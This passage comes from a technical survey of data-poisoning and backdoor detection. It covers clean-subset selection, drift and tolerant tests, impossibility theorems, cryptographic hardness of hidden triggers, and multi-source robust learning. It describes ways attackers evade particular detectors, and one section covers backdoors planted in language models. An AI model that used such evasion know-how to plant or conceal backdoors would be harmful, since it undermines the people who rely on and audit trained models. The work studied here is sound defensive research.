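On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, for all 12 attacks and at poisoning rates of up to 40% (of the whole dataset or of the attacked class, depending on the attack). It also selected fully clean sets from collections of traffic signs, faces and ImageNet photographs. With these sets, the defences worked about as well as with truly clean data. For example, I-BAU cut the success rate of a simple patch attack to 10.65%, compared with 96.55% when it used images picked at random from the poisoned dataset.

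The results at the lowest poisoning rates are less impressive than they look, because when 1% of a class is poisoned, 100 images picked from it at random will all be clean more than a third of the time. Meta-Sift also needs most examples to be clean. At a poisoning rate of 50%, its selections contained between 24% and 63% as much poison as random selections.

Zeng and colleagues also tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked and altered their poison to receive high weights. None of this poison got into the selected sets, but the alterations had ruined some of the attacks, cutting the success rate of Narcissus from 100% to below 10%. The patch attack still worked about 90% of the time, so its exclusion is better evidence that the method can resist such attackers.

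Meta-Sift keeps the images that are easiest to predict, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that its selections are unusually consistent. That may help defences that train on the selected images. But those images are not a random sample from P0, so a two-sample distance test could find a difference between them and a clean dataset.

### Using verified poison as well

SAGE, the filter by Han and colleagues, requires far fewer verified examples, but some of them must be poisoned. By default it uses 22 images from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. So few images can't train a classifier, so SAGE trains a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to give images with the same label similar embeddings. It then scores each suspect image i by its similarity to the verified images j:

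score(i) = Σ exp(τ·sim(i, j))·g(j) / Σ exp(τ·sim(i, j))

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and g(j) is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image. The constant τ, learned in training, controls how much the closest matches dominate the score. SAGE discards an image if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13, and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.8 to the two clean images of its own class and 0.3 to the other 18 clean images. Its score is 0.78, so SAGE discards it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.75, its score would be 0.34 and SAGE would keep it.

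Han and colleagues tested SAGE against seven clean-label attacks. For the three without a trigger, each using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it cut the success rate to between 0% and 5%. Without a defense, the rates were 15–35% for the weakest attack and 75–100% for the other two. Between 35% and 51% of the images SAGE removed were clean. It did less well against the four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from around 90% to 13% for Narcissus and to between 27% and 46% for the others. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder benchmark with 200 classes, it found about half of the 250 poisoned images. The attack then succeeded in two of 20 trials instead of six, a difference that could easily be chance.

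The same experiments tested Meta-Sift as a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Meta-Sift can reliably pick out some clean images even when it misses most of the poisoned ones.

SAGE doesn't help a defender decide whether a dataset is poisoned, because a defender with the two verified poisons it needs already knows. Finding those two may take a lot of work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an expert who never makes a mistake would have to examine about 200 random images to find them. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poison is mistakenly verified as clean, or if an attacker deliberately makes the poisons unlike one another.

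An unbalanced reference can cause false alarms even when it contains no poison. With a reference of two clean images from each of the ten classes, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images. With twenty clean images chosen at random, it wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200. Twenty random images will probably miss at least one class, and clean images from a missing class have nothing similar in the reference to match.

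### Honest differences can be larger than poison

Suppose the suspect photographs are clean but come from a region where 13% of road signs are speed-limit signs, instead of the 10% in the reference, and the two distributions otherwise match. The total variation distance between them is then 0.03. An attacker who poisons 1% of a dataset from the reference's own region can shift its distribution by at most 0.01. The clean dataset is therefore at least three times as far from the reference as the poisoned one.

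A legitimate difference between the data sources can also hide an attack. If only 9.1% of signs in the region are speed-limit signs, the attacker's 1% brings the share of "speed limit" labels back to 10.0%, and the label gap disappears.

Collecting more data makes false alarms more frequent. With 50,000 photographs in each set, a gap of 0.1 percentage points that no attack caused triggers the label test about 8% of the time, barely more often than if there were no gap. With 5 million in each set, it triggers the test almost every time. The test correctly detects that the distributions differ, but that difference alone doesn't show the defender whether there was an attack.

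Even datasets that look like random splits of one source can differ significantly. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found such a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. They also split photographs of objects by viewing angle. Their statistical test detected the difference, although it did not reduce a classifier's accuracy. Yet when they deliberately altered 10% of a test set in various ways, their best method detected the change only 66% of the time with 10,000 examples.

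Rabanser and colleagues suggest distinguishing harmful shifts from harmless ones by labeling the most unusual new examples and checking whether the existing model gets them right. This suits monitoring a finished model, but it's less useful against poisoning, where the harm comes from training on the data.

### Allowing for honest differences

A defender who knows which differences between the datasets are innocent can account for them in the comparison. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a wildlife camera whose reference images cover day and night. A batch of night images containing only wolves and owls is not suspicious, but an owl in a daytime batch is. The paper's test uses a version of MMD to compare examples with similar contexts, such as time of day, and averages the differences over the contexts in the new data. Ordinary shuffling would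 mix day and night images and create false alarms, so the test reassigns each example to the new batch with a probability that depends on its context. For example, if 80% of the pooled night images are new, each night image has an 80% chance of being assigned to the new batch.

Matching assumes that the reference includes every context that occurs in the suspect data, and that the recorded contexts account for all the differences not caused by poisoning. It also prevents the test from detecting any change that the context explains. An attacker who controls the context, for instance by writing the camera details attached to each photograph, may be able to exploit this.

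Comparing the samples one label at a time removes the effect of class proportions and concentrates the poison, but the defender then can't detect an attack that works only by changing those proportions. Differences within a class remain, as with the MNIST sixes.

**Calibrating on clean datasets.** A defender who can't list the differences that poisoning didn't cause may still be able to measure how large they usually are. Suppose the defender has 19 other clean datasets from various regions and years, and raises an alarm only if the suspect dataset is farther from the reference than all of them. If the suspect dataset is clean and comes from the same range of sources, it will trigger a false alarm at most one time in 20. This is the same calculation as the permutation p-value, with whole datasets in place of shuffles.

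The test can lose much of its power. If the largest gap in "speed limit" labels without poisoning is 4 percentage points, the attacker can poison about 4% of the data before the expected gap exceeds that, even if the defender has unlimited photographs. Cobb and Van Looveren make the same objection to turning down a detector's sensitivity. The 19 datasets also have to be free of poison, and few defenders who lack a clean reference will have that many clean datasets.

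**Tolerant testing.** The defender can also decide in advance how much difference is acceptable. A tolerant test must accept data within a distance ε₁ of the reference and reject data beyond a larger distance ε₂, and may do either in between. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many examples this takes. For k categories and a known reference distribution, the worst case is, up to constants and a logarithmic factor,

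√k/ε₂² + (k/ln k)·max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}

With a million categories and ε₂ = 10%, the defender needs 100,000 examples if there is no tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1% adds few examples, 1% adds about 70,000, and 5% raises the total to about 1.9 million. The second term is the same when the defender has only a sample of the reference distribution.

Tolerating contamination can require many more examples in other problems too. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing*, studied tests of how d normally distributed features vary together. With clean data, the tests need a number of examples proportional to d. If a small fixed fraction of the examples is contaminated, the number grows as d², which is enough to estimate the whole covariance matrix.

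*On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) describes dcMMD, a version of MMD that allows for a share ε₀ of one sample to have arbitrary values. It runs the usual permutation test but adds 2ε₀√(2K) to the threshold, where K is the largest value of the kernel. For the bell-shaped kernel, K is 1, so tolerating 1% adds 0.028. In the earlier example with the poison at 4, the MMD is 1.246 times the poisoning rate, so the attacker could replace about 2.3% of the data before the true distance even reached the added margin.

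More data can meet a tolerant test's larger sample requirement, but it won't help the test detect differences it is designed to accept. If honest datasets differ by 3% in total variation, ε₁ must be at least 3%, so a 1% poisoning of data that otherwise match the reference falls within the accepted range.

### What to check before relying on a reference

Choosing a reference that is less likely to be poisoned tends to make it a worse match for the suspect data. A reference from the same web crawl or supplier will resemble the suspect data closely, but the attacker may have tampered with both. One from an earlier year or an unrelated supplier is less likely to contain the same poison, but more likely to differ for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The defender therefore needs to know where the reference came from, who could have altered it, and whether it covers all the classes and conditions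 in the suspect data.

An alarm is worth investigating as a possible attack if the distance is larger than the distances between unpoisoned datasets of the same kind and remains so after matching the two datasets on their known differences. Even then, the poison could be in the reference rather than in the dataset being tested.

If the test raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that the data is clean unless the attacker had no access to the reference and the test could have detected a realistic amount of poison. The defender can check the test's power by planting known poison in a clean dataset and running the same comparison. This check won't uncover poison already in the reference, and its result applies only to attacks like the planted one.

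## What can no test do, with or without a reference?

A defender who knows nothing about a suspect dataset beyond its contents can't tell whether it is poisoned, however many examples it has. Knowing the clean distribution solves that problem. Even then, no single test can catch every attack, and some differences between datasets probably take too long to find.

### Two histories for one dataset

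Suppose 1% of a collection of road-sign photographs show a small yellow square on the sign, and all of those photographs are labeled "speed limit". A town may have put yellow inventory stickers on its speed-limit signs, or an attacker may have added the photographs to teach a model that the square means "speed limit". The photographs could be exactly the same in both cases.

Let Q be the distribution that the photographs come from. In the first history, Q is the clean distribution and there is no poison. In the second, P0 is Q without the marked photographs, Pb consists of the marked photographs, and

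Q = 0.99 P0 + 0.01 Pb

A test receives examples from Q either way, so it raises an alarm with the same probability, a, in both histories. If the dataset is clean, a is the false positive rate. If it is poisoned, a is the power, and the test misses the attack with probability 1 − a. The two error rates therefore add up to

a + (1 − a) = 1

No test does better than raising an alarm at random. More photographs don't help, because they come from Q too, and neither does weighing the evidence more carefully. A defender who initially thinks an attack is a tenth as likely as the inventory stickers should still think so after studying every photograph.

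The argument works for any property that some examples have and others lack, because one can call the examples with the property "poison" and the rest "clean". Most of these histories are absurd, but the defender needs outside knowledge to rule them out. For example, the defender has to know what a stop sign is to find one labelled "speed limit" suspicious.

### Natural features that work as triggers

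Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that real images have the same ambiguity. They added computer-generated hats to photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. Models trained on the altered images were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. A cat in a hat is unusual, but its label is correct and a clean dataset could contain one.

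Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". They also cite a finding that antlers push CIFAR-10 models towards "deer". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural counterparts of most types of planted backdoor occur in models trained on clean data.

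Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. They identify four common assumptions and explain how each can fail:

- **Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in a network's embeddings.** An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that blends in.
- **The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch.** A hat doesn't fit this description.
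- **Training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones.** Some clean-label poison does improve it.
- **The features a model needs all occur in more examples than the attacker can alter.** Real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input. Let g(k) be the average score that a model gives to the correct label of an example with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples with that feature. (For a poisoned example, "correct" means the label in the dataset.) The feature's strength is the effect of one more such example:

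s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor must raise g from a low value with no poisoned examples to a high value with all of them, so its strength must be large for some k. A natural feature that was even stronger would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to single out the weaker backdoor.

To measure strength, they trained 100,000 models for each attack, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training image affects the score of every other image. They then looked for a group of images that strongly raise one another's scores. They proved that the best group is exactly the set of backdoored images if the estimates are accurate enough and the trigger is strongest by a large enough margin. No known algorithm can always find the best group quickly, so in practice they used an approximate search and discarded the 10% or 20%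 of images with the highest scores.

The experiments covered eight attacks that poisoned 1.5% to 10% of the images. Without a defence, the models classified 11% to 76% of triggered test images correctly, compared with 83% to 85% with the defence. The defence lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed at first for one attack with a poisoning rate of 5%. Models were trained on half of the dataset, which already contained so many poisoned images that adding another made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The ranking by strength had an AUC of 61%, where 50% is chance. Training on 30% of the dataset instead raised the AUC to 99%. Khaddaj and colleagues could spot the failure because they had planted the poison themselves and could calculate the AUC, which a real defender could not have done. The method also can't establish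 that an attack took place, because a clean dataset has a strongest feature too, and the method would still discard a tenth of its images.

### When a mixture can be separated

Statisticians have found an exact condition for a closely related problem called mixture proportion estimation. The task is to estimate how much of a mixture comes from one of its two components, given a sample from the mixture and a sample from that component. A defender with plenty of verified poison but no clean data would face this problem, knowing Pb but not P0.

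Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, explain that the data alone do not determine the proportion. If examples that match the poison make up 1% of the dataset, the attacker might have planted all of them, or the clean source might have produced some or all of them. The data determine only the largest possible share of poison:

κ(P1|Pb) = inf P1(S)/Pb(S), over all sets S with Pb(S) > 0

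Here "inf" means, roughly, the smallest value. Suppose half of the attacker's examples are type A and half are type B, while the suspect dataset is 1% type A and 3% type B. Then at most 2% of the dataset can be poison, because with any more, type A would make up more than 1% of the dataset.

Replacing P1 with the mixture of P0 and Pb gives

κ(P1|Pb) = γ + (1 − γ)κ(P0|Pb)

The clean distribution P0 is **irreducible** with respect to the poison distribution Pb if κ(P0|Pb) is zero, meaning that P0 is not a mixture that includes any positive share of Pb. The largest possible share of poison then equals the poisoning rate γ. If P0 is not irreducible, the largest possible share exceeds γ, unless the whole dataset is poison.

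Suppose the poison consists of stop signs labelled "speed limit", and honest mistakes of exactly the same kind make up 0.2% of clean data. If the attacker poisons 1% of the dataset, the formula gives about 1.2%. With no attack, it gives 0.2%, so a defender who wrongly assumed irreducibility would conclude that the dataset was poisoned.

Irreducibility can hold even if clean data can take every value that poison takes. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, where the known component is at least as wide as the unknown one. Suppose clean numbers have mean 0 and poisoned numbers have mean 1, both with standard deviation 1. Clean numbers become ever rarer relative to poison as the values increase, so the condition holds, but a defender would need data from far out in the tail to use it.

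Zhu and colleagues describe several real problems in which irreducibility fails. A radiation detector, for example, may pick up background radiation at every energy that the source of interest emits. They prove that a weaker condition is enough if one knows, for some group of examples, the highest probability that an example in the group belongs to the known component. If server logs, again a form of outside knowledge, showed that the attacker had uploaded five-sixths of the mislabelled stop signs, the defender could multiply 1.2% by 5/6 to recover the true rate of 1%.

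A clean reference reverses the roles, because P0 is now the known component and Pb the unknown one. The same formula gives

1 − κ(P1|P0) = γ(1 − κ(Pb|P0))

The left side is the smallest poisoning rate that could explain the data. It is above zero whenever P1 differs from P0, so a defender who knows P0 can in principle detect any such attack with enough data. The true rate can be higher, because some of the attacker's examples may follow the clean distribution. If half of them do, a 2% poisoning rate produces the same data distribution as a 1% rate using only the other half's distribution.

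### No universal detector

Knowing P0 makes each attack detectable with enough data, but the amount needed has no upper limit. Pichler and colleagues asked whether one detector could work against every attack with a dataset of a given size. They consider four types of detector, in order of increasing information:

- **Type 0** has the trained model and a clean sample.
- **Type 1** has the training dataset and a clean sample.
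- **Type 2** has the training dataset and knows P0 exactly.
- **Type 3** has the training dataset and knows both P0 and Pb.

A defender with more information can always imitate one with less. A defender with the dataset can train a model on it, and one who knows P0 can generate clean samples. So if no Type 2 detector can do a task, no Type 0 or Type 1 detector can either, however large the clean sample.

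Pichler and colleagues measure a detector by α, the average of its false positive rate and its miss rate. Guessing gives an α of ½. If Pb could be arbitrarily close to P0, even Type 3 detectors would fail, so they consider only attacks with

TV(P0, Pb) ≥ 1 − β

A small β makes the problem look easy because, when β is 0.001 for example, someone who knew both distributions could tell whether almost any individual example was clean or poisoned.

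**Theorem 1** states that if the number of possible examples is infinite and β is above zero, no Type 2 detector can guarantee an α below ½. If there are K possible examples, the dataset must contain at least

N ≥ ½ ln 2α + √(¼(ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) ln(1/(2α)))

examples. For α = 0.1 and large K, this is about 1.27√(βK).

In the proof, all K possible examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks a random list of βK of them and takes poison only from this list. A clean example is on the list with probability at most β, so the two distributions are as far apart as the theorem requires. But a random entry from a random list is itself a random example, so the defender has no evidence of poisoning until an entry appears twice. As with shared birthdays in a group, repeats become likely once the number of draws reaches roughly the square root of the list's length. With a billion possible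 examples and β = 0.001, the list has a million entries, and the defender needs at least about 1,270 examples.

The formula doesn't contain γ, because the bound holds even if every example is poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only one example in a hundred comes from the list, so by the same reasoning the defender needs about 100 times as many examples.

Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for several well-known datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001.

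| Dataset | Possible examples | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| Adult (census records) | 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (medical records) | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2.2 million | 10¹ |

These figures are for a guarantee that covers every possible clean distribution, so they do not show how much data it takes to find poison among real handwritten digits. The count for MNIST includes every possible grey-pixel image, nearly all of which look like static, and the proof treats them all as equally likely.

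**Theorem 2** gives a dataset size that is large enough. A Type 2 detector with error α exists if

α > 2K exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²)

The detector compares how often each possible example occurs in the dataset with its probability under P0, and raises an alarm if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least γ(1 − β)/2. For Iris, this theorem requires 44 trillion examples even if the whole dataset is poison, whereas Theorem 1 requires about 60. Most of this gap comes from a crude proof. The identity-testing rate that Canonne reviews, √k/ε², gives about 1,500 examples, up to a constant factor.

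If β is zero, clean and poisoned examples never coincide, and the lower bound disappears. A defender who knows P0 can flag any example that is impossible under P0. Pichler and colleagues say that detection is always possible in this case, although the dataset must be large enough to include some poison.

Even a large clean sample is not enough to guarantee that a defender can detect poisoning. Suppose an enormous set of photographs is split in half at random, with clean data drawn from one half and poisoned data from the other. Until photographs start to repeat, every photograph in the suspect dataset is new to the defender, whether it is clean or poisoned. A perfect detector would exist, as Pan and colleagues infer from this kind of separation, but the defender couldn't learn it from any realistic sample.

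Defenders can avoid the impossibility result by limiting which distributions they consider. In a third theorem, Pichler and colleagues show that a Type 1 detector with enough clean data can come arbitrarily close to the best Type 3 detector if and only if the permitted distributions are limited enough for a detector to learn from clean samples to recognise data from elsewhere. They conclude that a useful detector has to make specific assumptions about the data or the attacker.

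### What counts as an effective attack

By Theorem 1, for every detector there is some combination of clean distribution and attack that defeats it. Esfandiari and colleagues fix one test and prove that it detects every attack that meets their definition of "effective". Both results can hold if the attacks that defeat this test don't meet that definition.

The detectors also receive different data. A Type 2 detector has only the training dataset and P0, while the Conformal Separability Test also needs a separate input with the trigger, and compares how models trained on the clean and suspect datasets respond to it. This difference isn't enough to explain the different conclusions, because Pichler and colleagues also analyse detectors that have P0, the dataset and an individual input to classify. These detectors can't guarantee better results than guessing either if clean and triggered cases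 are equally likely and there are infinitely many possible examples.

The meaning of "effective" matters more. Pichler and colleagues require the clean and poison distributions to be far apart, but the poison doesn't have to affect a model. Esfandiari and colleagues require training on the poisoned data to change which labels are plausible for the triggered input, and their test measures this change.

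The random list in the proof of Theorem 1 would make a poor backdoor, since training on some of its entries teaches a model nothing about the others. A practical trigger usually has a pattern that the model can learn, and a defender might find it too. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't settle whether a useful attack can escape every test when the defender knows P0. Without a reference, a useful attack can look like an innocent feature of the data, as in the example of the hats.

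### Keeping the test secret

An attacker who knows which test the defender will run needs to evade only that test. In the toy example by Pichler and colleagues, the attack that the KS test missed (p = 0.238) relies on symmetry. The detector multiplies each point by its label, which puts clean points around (1, 1), and measures the result along a fixed direction. The attacker flips the label and moves the point so that the new measurement mirrors the old one around the clean average. Clean measurements follow a symmetric bell curve, so mirroring them doesn't change their distribution.

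In the perpendicular direction, the poisoned points' average is about seven standard deviations from the clean average. If the defender had picked a secret direction at random, the expected gap would have exceeded the KS test's 5% threshold for about 95% of directions.

For the same purpose, Cheng and colleagues apply random polynomials to both samples before comparing them. They call this a keyed test. As in cryptography, the attacker may know how the method works but not the key, which here is the set of polynomials. The defender draws new polynomials for every test.

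In their simulations, clean numbers followed the standard normal distribution and poisoned numbers were either −q or q, with q between 0.5 and 3. Nine polynomials were enough to detect the poison reliably in samples of 50 numbers, but they worked less well when q was very large. For such q, a polynomial of odd degree maps the two poisoned values to opposite extremes, where they still balance each other and the Mann–Whitney test misses them. A polynomial of even degree maps both to the same extreme, so the test detects them.

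The defender also needs a large set of possible keys. The polynomials in the simulations had a degree of at most four and coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. Adding a constant or reversing every sign doesn't affect the Mann–Whitney test, so there are at most 39 different tests, and an attacker could check poison against all of them. Cheng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can submit data and then watch whether the model changes may learn which poison gets through. The method also requires data that the defender knows to be safe.

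Keeping the test secret doesn't get around Theorem 1. The theorem covers detectors that make random choices, and the attacker's random list doesn't depend on which test the defender uses.

### Differences that take too long to find

The limits so far apply even to a defender with unlimited computing power. A real defender may also fail because finding the difference would take too long.

Suppose clean examples have d independent features, each following the standard normal distribution. Poisoned examples differ only along one secret direction, where their values fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why researchers call these distributions "Gaussian pancakes". A defender who knows the direction can measure along it and see the layers. Along almost any other direction, the layers blur into an ordinary bell curve.

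Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, describes such a distribution as a "backdoored" Gaussian. Its total variation distance from the clean distribution can exceed ½, yet under widely held cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two noticeably better than by guessing. The obstacle is computation, since Song proves that a search through all directions would find the secret one with a number of examples that grows only as a power of d.

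But the number of directions to search grows exponentially with the number of features. With 1,000 features and layers 0.04 standard deviations apart, the defender has to look within a degree or two of the secret direction to see the layers. The chance that a random direction is that close is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

*Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that no shortcut exists. It proves that an efficient algorithm for distinguishing pancakes from clean data would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) links the task more directly to learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations that contain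 small random errors. Many encryption schemes are based on LWE. These hardness results require the layers to be slightly fuzzy, because an efficient algorithm by Bruna and colleagues finds the direction when the layers are perfectly thin.

These results assume that every example in the suspect dataset is poisoned. Lower poisoning rates can't be easier to detect, because a defender with an efficient test for 1% poison could also use it to tell an all-poison dataset from an all-clean one, by adding 99 newly generated clean examples for each suspect example.

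Other researchers have proved limits for particular kinds of test without relying on cryptography. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021) describes an earlier limit for algorithms that can only obtain averages of bounded functions, much like the distances built from averages. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues studied tests that calculate a polynomial from the data and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold, in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025). They assume that the values along the secret direction match the bell curve in their first m moments, which are the averages of x, x², up to xᵐ.

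With d features, about d examples are enough in principle to detect the difference. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when m moments match, a polynomial test needs roughly d^(m/4) examples, unless its degree grows as a power of d, which makes the test extremely slow. Ignoring constants, with 1,000 features and 12 matching moments, about a thousand examples are enough in principle, but a practical polynomial test needs about a billion.

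An attacker may not be able to use such a hidden pattern as a backdoor, because the model would have to learn it too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model learns what counts as a trigger only from the labels of the poisoned data. If training installs the backdoor, then training is an efficient way to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so an attacker can't install a rule this way if no efficient algorithm can learn it. A defender with as many examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger, could run the same procedure and recover the rule.

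Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack's success rose together with the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule. When the secret was based on a hard problem related to learning with errors (LWE), both stayed at chance.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a dataset contains poison. It also leaves out attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs instead of relying only on their labels. The defender needs representative examples of the trigger, which someone with only a suspect dataset does not have.

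## Can several data sources check one another?

A defender with no clean data may still know where each part of a dataset came from. Road-sign photographs might come from ten suppliers, typing data from thousands of phones, or a web crawl in monthly batches. If an attacker controls only some of these sources, the defender can compare the sources with one another, and the uncompromised ones serve as the reference.

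### Comparing every pair

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every pair of sources.
2. Set a threshold a little above the distances that chance produces between honest sources.
3. Keep each source that is within the threshold of more than half of the others.
4. Train on the sources that remain.

Suppose ten suppliers, A to J, each deliver 5,000 photographs of road signs. An attacker controls H, I and J, and 5% of their photographs are stop signs with a sticky note and the label "speed limit". The share of "speed limit" labels is 10.3, 9.6, 10.1, 9.8, 10.6, 9.9 and 10.2% for A to G, and 14.2, 14.9 and 14.4% for H to J. The defender uses the gap in this share as the distance. Here are some of the 45 gaps, in percentage points:

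| | A | B | E | H | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| E | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| H | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| J | 4.1 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The gap between two honest suppliers has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so it will rarely exceed a threshold of 2 points. The defender keeps a supplier if it is within that threshold of at least five of the other nine. Suppliers A to G are each close enough to six others, while H, I and J are each close enough to only two. The defender therefore keeps A to G, the seven honest suppliers.

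If the attacker also controls E, F and G and poisons them in the same way, A to D have only three close neighbours each, while the six corrupted suppliers have five each. The defender then discards all the honest suppliers and trains on the corrupted ones. This is worse than doing nothing, because it raises the share of poisoned photographs in the training data from 3% to 5%.

| Corrupted suppliers | Neighbours of an honest supplier | Neighbours of a corrupted supplier | Suppliers kept |
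|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | The 7 honest ones |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | The 6 honest ones |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | The 6 corrupted ones |

An attacker can also stay within the threshold. Poisoning 1% of a supplier's photographs raises the share of "speed limit" labels by only 0.9 points, so the defender would normally keep that supplier.

### A distance that reflects what a model learns

Many differences between datasets have no effect on a trained model. Researchers who study learning from several sources therefore often use the **discrepancy distance**:

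disc(S, S′) = sup |R_S(h) − R_S′(h)|, over all models h in a chosen class

Here R_S(h) is the average loss of model h on dataset S, such as the share of examples it misclassifies, and h belongs to a class of models, such as all linear classifiers. The distance is large if some model in the class does well on one dataset and badly on the other. Because this distance is also built from averages, it shrinks in proportion to the poisoning rate γ.

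If there are only two possible labels, the defender can estimate the discrepancy by flipping every label in one dataset, merging it with the other and training a classifier on the merged data. If the datasets are the same size and the best classifier has error rate e, the discrepancy is 1 − 2e. For two identical datasets, every example appears once with each label, so e is 50% and the discrepancy is zero.

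Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, assume that the defender has a small trusted dataset T. They give source i, with m_i examples, a weight w_i. The weights add up to 1 and minimise

Σ w_i·disc(S_i, T) + λ√(Σ w_i²/m_i)

The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data, and the second favours using as much data as possible. When λ is very large, all sources are trusted equally. When it is near zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to T.

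They tested this on 60 groups of 500 animal photographs, with one group trusted. They corrupted some or all of the other 59 groups in six ways, such as shuffling labels or blurring images, and trained classifiers for 85 attributes of the animals. With 50 groups corrupted, their method clearly beat training on the trusted group alone in 442 of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption, and roughly matched it in the other 68. The method can work when most sources are bad because which sources count depends on the trusted data rather than a majority vote. But these corruptions affected whole groups, which makes them far easier to notice than a few poisoned examples.

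### Learning without trusted data

In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) assume that fewer than half of the sources are corrupted, instead of relying on a trusted dataset. They use the discrepancy distance in the pairwise procedure. Any source they keep is close to at least one honest source, so training on it can't raise the model's error by much.

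Suppose there are M sources with m examples each, and the attacker controls a fraction c of the sources. For many common classes of model, the trained model's error exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

1/√((1 − c)Mm) + c/√m

The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data, and the second is the error the attack adds. Honest sources differ by about 1/√m by chance, so a corrupted source can deviate by about that much without standing out. If all the corrupted sources deviate in the same direction, they shift the combined data by about c/√m.

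For ten suppliers with 5,000 photographs each, three of them corrupted, the formula gives 0.0053 + 0.0042, or about 0.010. An honest supplier training alone would get about 0.014, so honest suppliers can gain by sharing data even when they know that some of the others are malicious. With 1,000 suppliers and the same 30% corrupted, the first term falls to 0.0005, but the second doesn't change. Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that for any learning method there are cases where the error exceeds c/(8m) with probability above 5%, however many sources there are. Adding sources therefore can't fully make up for having few examples in each.

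To bring the excess error down to ε, the number of examples needed per source is at most about

(1/ε²)·(1/√((1 − c)M) + c)²

again up to constants and logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.01 in the ten-supplier example, this is about 4,600.

Merging the sources before training removes this advantage. Suppose a fifth of honest photographs show a faded sign, and a sign can have only two labels. The seven honest suppliers deliver 7,000 faded signs with the right label. The attacker, who controls 15,000 photographs, adds 7,000 faded signs with the wrong one. The two labels are then equally common in the merged dataset, and remain so if everyone delivers a hundred times as many photographs. A defender who keeps the suppliers separate can see that seven agree on one label and three on the other. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that an attacker can leave any method that merges the data first with an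 error above c/(8(1 − c)), which is 5.4% when c is 30%.

However, their guarantee covers accuracy on clean data, which a backdoor doesn't have to reduce. When the loss is the error rate, a source with 0.1% of its examples poisoned has a discrepancy of at most 0.001 from clean data. Chance differences between sources of 5,000 examples are around ten times larger, so the procedure would keep the poisoned source.

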